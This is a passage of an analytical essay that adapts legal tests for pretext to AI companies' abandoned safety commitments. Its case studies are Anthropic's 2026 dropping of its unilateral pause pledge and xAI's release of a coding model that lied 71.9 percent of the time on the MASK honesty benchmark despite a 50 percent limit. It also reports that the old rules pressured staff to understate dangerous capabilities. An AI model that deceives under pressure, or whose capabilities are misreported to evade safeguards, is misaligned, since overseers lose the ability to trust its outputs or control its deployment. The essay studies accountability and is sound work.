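A false explanation does not make the new policy bad, and critics shouldn't demand the old policy back just because they exposed a pretext. Chief Justice Roberts took the same view in the census case when he left the Commerce Department free to try again. But both traditions limit what judges may undo or punish, and neither gives donors, employees or legislators any reason to believe what a company tells them.

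The better answer is that a company wrongs the people who relied on its commitment when it conceals its reason for breaking it. Gonzalez Rogers cited a rule of California law that a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can be fraud. A company that gives a reason for breaking its promise similarly implies that it acted for that reason. People who relied on the promise use the explanation to decide what to do next. Musk, for example, went on paying for OpenAI's offices after he left the board, at a cost of just under $10 million. A donor who hears that a charity needs investors to continue its work may keep giving, but he will probably stop if he hears that its managers want to be billionaires. An engineer who took a job because of a safety pledge, or a legislator who postponed a bill because of one, faces a similar decision.

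A critic still has to show that people relied on the commitment. OpenAI argued that Musk hadn't relied on its assurances, citing his testimony that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". The judge left that question for the jury. If a company reserved the right to change its policy, reliance is less reasonable but still counts for something, as in the DACA case.

The commitment can show which motives matter. If the smoke-alarm company had promised only to have every model tested, wanting more sales would be an ordinary reason to stop, and most people would suspect it anyway. But the company also promised never to cut the tests short to increase sales, so hiding that motive deceives customers about something it promised them. Title VII specifies which motives employers may not act on, and a company sometimes sets the same kind of limit for itself. The case for exposing a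 hidden profit motive is therefore strongest when the company has ruled that motive out in its commitment or denied it in its explanation.

### Who has to prove what

In court, an employer that gives no reason loses once the claimant has made a prima facie case. Outside court, there is no penalty for a company that stays silent or a critic who makes a groundless accusation, and no judge to dismiss weak claims. If the public expected companies to disprove every suspicion, critics could do a lot of harm just by voicing one.

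The burden of production is still worth keeping. A critic who can quote a definite commitment and show that the company dropped or weakened it has grounds to ask for a specific reason. California already requires something similar of the largest developers when they change their safety frameworks. Proof of such a reversal is weaker evidence than Green's prima facie case, because it rules out none of the many innocent reasons companies have for abandoning commitments.

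The burden of persuasion should stay with the critic, even though the company holds nearly all the evidence. In Ann Hopkins's case, O'Connor thought the employer should bear the risk of unclear evidence, but only where the employee had already proved a forbidden motive. A critic who has found a document like Brockman's notes can fairly ask the company to show that it would have acted the same way regardless. Evidence that the company profited isn't enough to justify that request, because most companies profit from dropping an expensive promise.

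Courts need a fixed standard of proof because they have to decide for one side or the other. Members of the public can remain undecided, and what they should require depends on what they plan to do. Let B be the benefit of acting on a suspicion that turns out to be right, and C the cost of acting on one that turns out to be wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability of pretext is greater than

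C / (B + C)

If acting on a charge of pretext would do as much harm if the charge is false as good if it is true, the threshold for acting is a 50 percent probability that it is true, the same as in a civil trial. Publicly calling an executive a liar might do four times as much harm if the charge is false as good if it is true, so the threshold would be 80 percent. Politely asking to see the board minutes might do four times as much good if the charge is true as harm if it is false, so 20 percent would be enough.

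Judges also vary the standard depending on what is at stake. Musk asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company before the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused, writing that the founders' emails, "though highly suggestive," did not by themselves show that he was likely to win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She later let his claims go to trial, which required only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in his favour.

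### Sorting the standards

| Standard | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the company to the reason it first gave | Largely intact | Public statements have dates, so anyone can tell which reasons came later |
| Contemporaneous records | Largely intact | They are as informative as in court, though the company chooses which ones to publish |
| Consistency between audiences | Largely intact | Anyone can compare what a company tells the press, its staff and its investors |
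| Departures from the company's own procedure | Largely intact | A published policy may say who has to approve a change, though actual practice may differ |
| A permitted but not automatic inference from a false reason | Largely intact | Companies also give false reasons by mistake, or to hide something harmless |
| Comparators | With changes | Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they differ in many ways |
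| Same-decision showing | With changes | Nobody can question the decision-makers, so past conduct has to serve instead |
| Standard of proof | With changes | It should depend on what the reader will do with the conclusion |
| Ruling against a party that gives no reason | No | Most companies have no duty to answer |
| Treating a gap in the record as evidence | No | No company has to certify that its published record is complete |
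| Presumption that officials acted properly | No | It depends on their public office |

To hold a company to its first reason, outsiders have to decide which statement counts as the first. The fairest choice is usually the fullest official explanation from the day of the announcement, rather than a hurried remark to a reporter the evening before. Under *Chenery*, a court ignores reasons that an agency adds later. Outsiders need not go that far, because a late reason may be a good argument for the new policy. But they should give it little weight as evidence of why the company acted, unless an older document supports it.

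Comparators need the most rethinking. In Foster's case, the justices could compare each rejected juror with dozens of others. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, they differ in size and funding, and they watch one another closely. If three of them drop similar commitments in the same year, they may all have the same good reason, or two may have followed the first. Such comparisons can also be misleading. In the White House study, a company that made no images scored as well on image labelling as one that had built a labelling system.

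A better comparator is often the same company at another time or in another part of its business. Suppose a company says it ended a safety test because its competitors don't run one. If competitors weren't running one when the company promised the test, the stated reason was already true then and can't by itself explain the change. A critic can also check how the company treats other precautions that competitors don't take. If it kept the cheap ones and dropped only the test that delayed its products, competition is at best part of the explanation. The company might answer that competitors threaten its business much more now than when it made the promise, which would be a real difference if its sales figures support this.

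The same method can partly replace the same-decision showing. An employer that fails to make this showing in court can lose the case, but a company can publicly claim at no risk that it would have made the same decision anyway, so its claim is weak evidence. Evidence from a time when the unacceptable motive was absent, or from people who did not share it, is stronger. In 2017, all of OpenAI's founders, including Musk, worried that donations would not be enough. Their worry is fairly good evidence that OpenAI would have looked for investors even if Brockman had never thought about making billions, but much weaker evidence that it would have chosen the same terms, such as letting investors' profits exceed $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share of the rest.

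Judge Lin could draw conclusions from what was missing in the Pentagon's record because the government had certified that record to the court. When a company publishes documents about a reversal, it may have others that support or contradict its explanation, so a gap is much weaker evidence. The presumption of regularity also doesn't apply to companies, since their executives are not public officials. Without it, outsiders should start from how often companies in similar positions give false reasons, and nobody has measured that for AI companies.

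## Two test cases: Anthropic's pause commitment and xAI's honesty threshold

Anthropic explained its February 2026 reversal more fully than companies usually do. It published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and an announcement, the employee who led the rewrite posted a long essay, and its chief science officer gave TIME his reasons. The policy, the essay and the interview all mention competition with other AI developers, so a critic cannot call it a hidden motive. It is still unclear why competition mattered to the company. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world would be less safe. It would also have lost customers and revenue by pausing alone.

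### The old promise and the new one

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay new models if it became able to build them before it could meet its own safety requirements. It later called the policy "a public commitment" to build and release models that could cause catastrophe only if its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause so that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the U.S. government to act.

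Version 3.0 has no general commitment to pause. Anthropic turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the protections already in place. In an appendix, it still promised to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its competitors with such models can show that theirs are safe. Williams and Freund describe the difference as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it is well ahead.

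This counts as a reversal even though the old promise was conditional, because Anthropic gave up the strict starting point before any rival had triggered the clause. It acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### Whether the explanations agree

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the essay, helped devise such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He is married to one of the company's founders, so he has a financial interest in its success. The reasons in the three written explanations overlap but are not identical.

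| Reason | Policy | Announcement | Karnofsky's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous | In passing | Yes | Yes |
| The political climate is against regulation | No | Yes | Yes, but as old news |
| One company cannot achieve the strictest safeguards alone | In passing | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals would move ahead during a pause | Main reason | Not in its summary of reasons | Yes |
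| The old rules distorted the company's risk assessments | No | No | Yes |

All five reasons could be true together, so the differences are not contradictions. But the announcement's summary omits the reason the argument needs, the one about rivals. If tests are ambiguous, governments will not help, and the safeguards are out of reach, the old policy would require a company to stop. Those three facts justify dropping the commitment only if stopping would do more harm than good, and Anthropic's argument for that depends on what its rivals would do.

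Anthropic also did not use the word "pause" in the announcement, although Karnofsky called the move away from unilateral pausing the biggest change in the new version. Someone who read only the announcement would learn that the company had adopted "more realistic unilateral commitments", which is a softer account than the policy gives. But the company published both on the same day and linked them, which makes it less likely that it was trying to hide the change.

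A more serious discrepancy concerns the old policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had previously committed to safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*, wrote that the policy had always had language "specifically flagging" that the company might drop key commitments if others did not adhere to similar ones. The escape clause supports Karnofsky, so Anthropic made the old promise sound more rigid than it was, which also made the case for replacing it look stronger. The likely innocent explanation is that the drafter was summarizing the main text and ignored a footnote.

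Karnofsky also differs from the announcement on what prompted the change. He wrote that the company had not just discovered that strong government action was unlikely, and that he saw the rewrite mainly as a way to correct design flaws. Under the old rules, admitting to a dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not think the company had given in to that pressure. He acknowledged that his account differed from the company leadership's and said he believed both were honest.

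In the TIME interview, the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competition to explain the change and denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". The denial is hard to reconcile with the text of the two policies. But it concerns how large the change was and gives little information about the reason for it.

The research on lying suggests giving these differences modest weight. People who worked on a decision for a year remember it differently from one another, and a company with a cover story would probably have made its explanations more consistent.

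### What Anthropic had said about competition before

The escape clause is the best evidence that the worry about rivals is genuine and not a rationalization invented after the reversal. The company wrote the broader version of the clause 16 months earlier, when its promise was winning praise and admitting the worry weakened that promise. Karnofsky's essay also quotes the 2023 post in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies. METR warned there that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones raced ahead, and suggested writing in some flexibility.

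But a worry Anthropic already had in 2023 cannot by itself explain why it later dropped the promise. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, so every rival was free to race ahead at the time. By 2026, according to Williams and Freund, 11 others had adopted similar frameworks. On paper, Anthropic's competitors were under more restraint than when it made the promise, so something else must have changed.

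Anthropic answers that it had expected governments to step in before the costly safeguards were required. That is plausible, since 2023 was a high point for interest in AI regulation. The company's models had also come much closer to the levels that would trigger those safeguards, and it had far more revenue to lose. Karnofsky wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much for security.

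Critics point instead to how Anthropic staff had described the promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected statements in which they presented it as firm. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. Oliver Habryka, a prominent commenter on the forum where Karnofsky posted his essay, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another critic, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that the company had used this impression to recruit people worried about safety and to dismiss its opponents.

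Defenders have answered some of this criticism. Hubinger said he had described where the lines were, not promised that they would never move. Karnofsky replied to commenters that he had seen few specific examples of people who made important plans because of the commitment. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that he and others had made the promise sound more ironclad than they should have, and that this "merits criticism".

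The critics are right that Anthropic let people rely on more than the text guaranteed. Williams and Freund, who broadly accept its reasons, also fault it for failing to correct the impression. This shows that people had good grounds to expect a true explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether they got one, because a company can oversell a promise and later break it for the reason it gives.

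### Procedure and timing

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Anthropic described these rules as similar to the previous ones. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the rewrite, though only "very recently", and nothing public suggests that anyone skipped a step. But he notes that the 2023 text had implied a higher bar for changing commitments than the company applied.

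Anthropic committed to recording the differences from the prior draft in a changelog, but the changelog is less detailed than that procedure implies. The entry for version 2.2, which altered a footnote about corrupt insiders, has a full paragraph of explanation. The entry for version 3.0 describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. This is a small departure from the procedure, because a total rewrite is hard to itemize.

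On timing, *Breeden* suggests asking when the decision-makers began to consider the change. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025. Drake Thomas recalled discussion of something like it in January 2025, and said that many staff could see similar drafts for at least three months before publication.

Those dates nearly rule out the Pentagon's ultimatum of February 24, 2026, as the cause. So does Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which dates one of the replacement goals to February 19, five days before the ultimatum. The ultimatum also concerned what the military could do with Claude, not when Anthropic would stop training. Anthropic's refusal shows that it would sometimes keep a costly restriction, though losing one customer costs much less than pausing for years.

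The dates do not rule out money as a motive. Anthropic was already competing for customers and investors in early 2025, and the board gave its approval after another year of rapid growth. Mowshowitz and other critics can also point to an entry that Anthropic posted two weeks before the reversal. In it, the company concluded that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 has a higher threshold and no such obligation.

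The entry supports both sides. It is dated before the reversal, and in it the company expressed the same doubt about its tests that it later gave as a reason for the change. It also shows that the old rules were about to become burdensome. A sincere company and one motivated by money would both be likely to reconsider a rule then, because neither would have had much reason to find out earlier what obeying it would involve.

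### Whether the reasons fit the decision

The evidence Anthropic cited for one of its reasons supports it poorly. To show that a single company could not achieve the strictest safeguards, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which judged its highest level of security against theft, level 5, "currently not possible". But the security standard in the new list of industry recommendations is roughly level 4. Anthropic said it meant level 5 only as an illustration, which may be true, and Karnofsky thought even protection against state-backed hackers would require a long slowdown. Still, saying that a safeguard is too burdensome for one company to adopt alone is different from saying that it is impossible, and readers of the announcement could easily confuse the two claims.

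The ambiguity of the tests also does not clearly justify weaker commitments. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would help someone make biological weapons, it added safeguards. In the announcement, it instead used ambiguity to explain why it could not persuade governments and rivals to act. That argument is reasonable, but it again depends on what rivals do.

If the problem is that no company can safely stop alone, a sincere company should want a law that stops everyone. Williams and Freund made this point in March 2026 and judged that Anthropic's advocacy fell short of what its own reasoning implied. Anthropic's record before the reversal is mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, and the company had endorsed California's SB 53. But Gallagher objects that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with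 SB 53 defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz argued that Amodei had often dismissed a pause in his essays and so had helped create the political climate that Anthropic then gave as a reason for its reversal.

Anthropic's later conduct fits better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on using AI models to build their successors. He also wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly endorsed. Amodei's proposals are weaker evidence than proposals from 2025 would have been, because by November 2026 the company had faced months of criticism from safety researchers, which gave it a separate motive to ask for regulation.

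### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 but did not restore the commitment. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its remaining promises did not cover, and Anthropic described the change as mostly clarification. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. In version 3.4, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research again and reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full risk reports. That version was still the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

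Anthropic has kept up with at least some of what replaced its pause commitment. It reported in October that it had met, nearly three months early, a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards.

On November 30, shortly after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to release, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new models. The accounts may differ partly because Amodei described several measures, including an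 earlier hold on new releases while the company improved its filters against misuse.

A company that cared only about revenue would be less likely to do this, so the delay is some evidence for the safety argument, though limited because investors did not seem to mind. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, although the company could not have been sure of that beforehand. After the reversal, Mowshowitz promised to admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but six weeks is probably too short to count.

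The delay also makes the February explanation somewhat less convincing. Kaplan had told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." Nine months later the company delayed training without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The two positions are compatible if a short delay is harmless but a long one would lose the company its lead. But then the argument about rivals applies only to long pauses, and the company could have kept a commitment to short ones.

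### A finding on Anthropic

The safety argument probably played more than an insignificant part in the change, so a pretext in the narrow sense is unlikely. The worry about rivals appears in documents from 2023 and 2024, employees discussed the change for a year, and several people with different views of the old policy gave overlapping reasons.

The motive was probably mixed. Karnofsky acknowledged that commercial costs mattered to him, writing that companies should seek "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", partly because a company that ignored its business would fall behind and lose its influence over safety. On that view, the two motives are hard to separate because staying competitive is also how a company makes AI safer. The official explanations are incomplete, because neither the policy nor the announcement gives lost revenue as a reason.

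The public evidence does not settle whether the commercial interest was decisive. The same-decision question is whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment if a pause had cost it no revenue but had still let rivals move ahead. If so, money was decisive. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that it was. She thinks the gaps in the announcement and the timing are each 1.5 times as likely if money was decisive, and the old escape clause and the recent delay are each 0.7 times as likely. Multiplying the four ratios gives 1.1, which raises the probability that money was decisive to only 52 percent. A more suspicious observer might use 2 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, and reach 72 percent. A more trusting one might use 1.2 and 0.5, and reach 26 percent. These figures are invented, but none is unreasonable. Any of the three observers would have grounds to ask for the board's records,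 but not to call anyone a liar.

The most useful records would be the drafts from 2025, with their dates and comments. The safety argument about rivals was probably the reason for the decision if it appeared in early drafts, before anybody had estimated what a pause would cost, and probably wasn't if it first appeared after a forecast of lost sales. Minutes of the board's discussion with the trust would show what the directors thought they were approving. Outsiders could also compare what the company later does with a private document Karnofsky mentions, on when a unilateral pause would be a good idea.

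In the new policy, Anthropic also promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, unless it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. No rival could overtake it during a short pause in that situation, so the safety argument for continuing would no longer apply, though the commercial one would. Keeping the promise would therefore be strong evidence that Anthropic meant what it wrote in February. However, Anthropic itself decides whether it has a clear lead, which weakens the promise as a test.

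### xAI's 50 percent limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a much narrower reason, which makes it easier to check. The account here comes from Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. The group campaigns on such cases, so the finding depends on its having described xAI's documents accurately.

In August 2025, xAI published a risk management framework, six months after the deadline it had accepted at an international summit in Seoul. Under the framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on MASK. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for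 coding.

We can test most of that explanation without knowing an executive's motives. Whether the framework exempts coding models is a matter of fact, and Gallagher describes the limit as covering any model. The score also exceeded the limit by almost 22 percentage points, while chance would normally move the result by about three points if the test has about a thousand questions.

The timing is more informative than in Anthropic's case. xAI released the model one week after publishing the framework, so it was almost certainly working on the model while writing the framework. If xAI had already decided that coding models were different, it could have added a sentence to exempt them. It apparently did not, which suggests that someone thought of the exemption after seeing the score, or that the people who wrote the framework were not talking to the people who built the model.

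The exemption has some justification, since MASK mostly tests what a model tells people under pressure, and a high score may be weak evidence that it writes honest code. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control, which the limit was meant to address, is greater for models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. If so, xAI exempted the kind of model for which the limit mattered most.

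xAI's later conduct gives its explanation some support. It went on to release Grok 4.1 Thinking, a general model, with a score that Gallagher calls an "honesty rate" of 49 percent and places just below the threshold. That makes sense only if 49 percent is the share of lies. A company that applies the limit to general models and not to coding models is at least following the distinction it announced. With a thousand questions, though, a score of 49 percent is too close to 50 to show that the model really met the limit. Another coding model would be a better comparator, particularly if xAI had held one back because of its score.

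On Gallagher's account, the evidence is strong that xAI departed from its published limit, and fairly strong that the exemption was a post hoc rationalization. The evidence that xAI was hiding another motive is weak. The obvious motive would be to release the model on schedule, but careless drafting would produce the same documents. As in *Hicks*, discrediting the stated reason does not identify the real one. An email from before the test in which someone at xAI assumed the limit covered only general models would show that the company did not invent the exemption afterwards. An email asking how to get a model with a score of 71.9 percent past the framework would come close to proving pretext.
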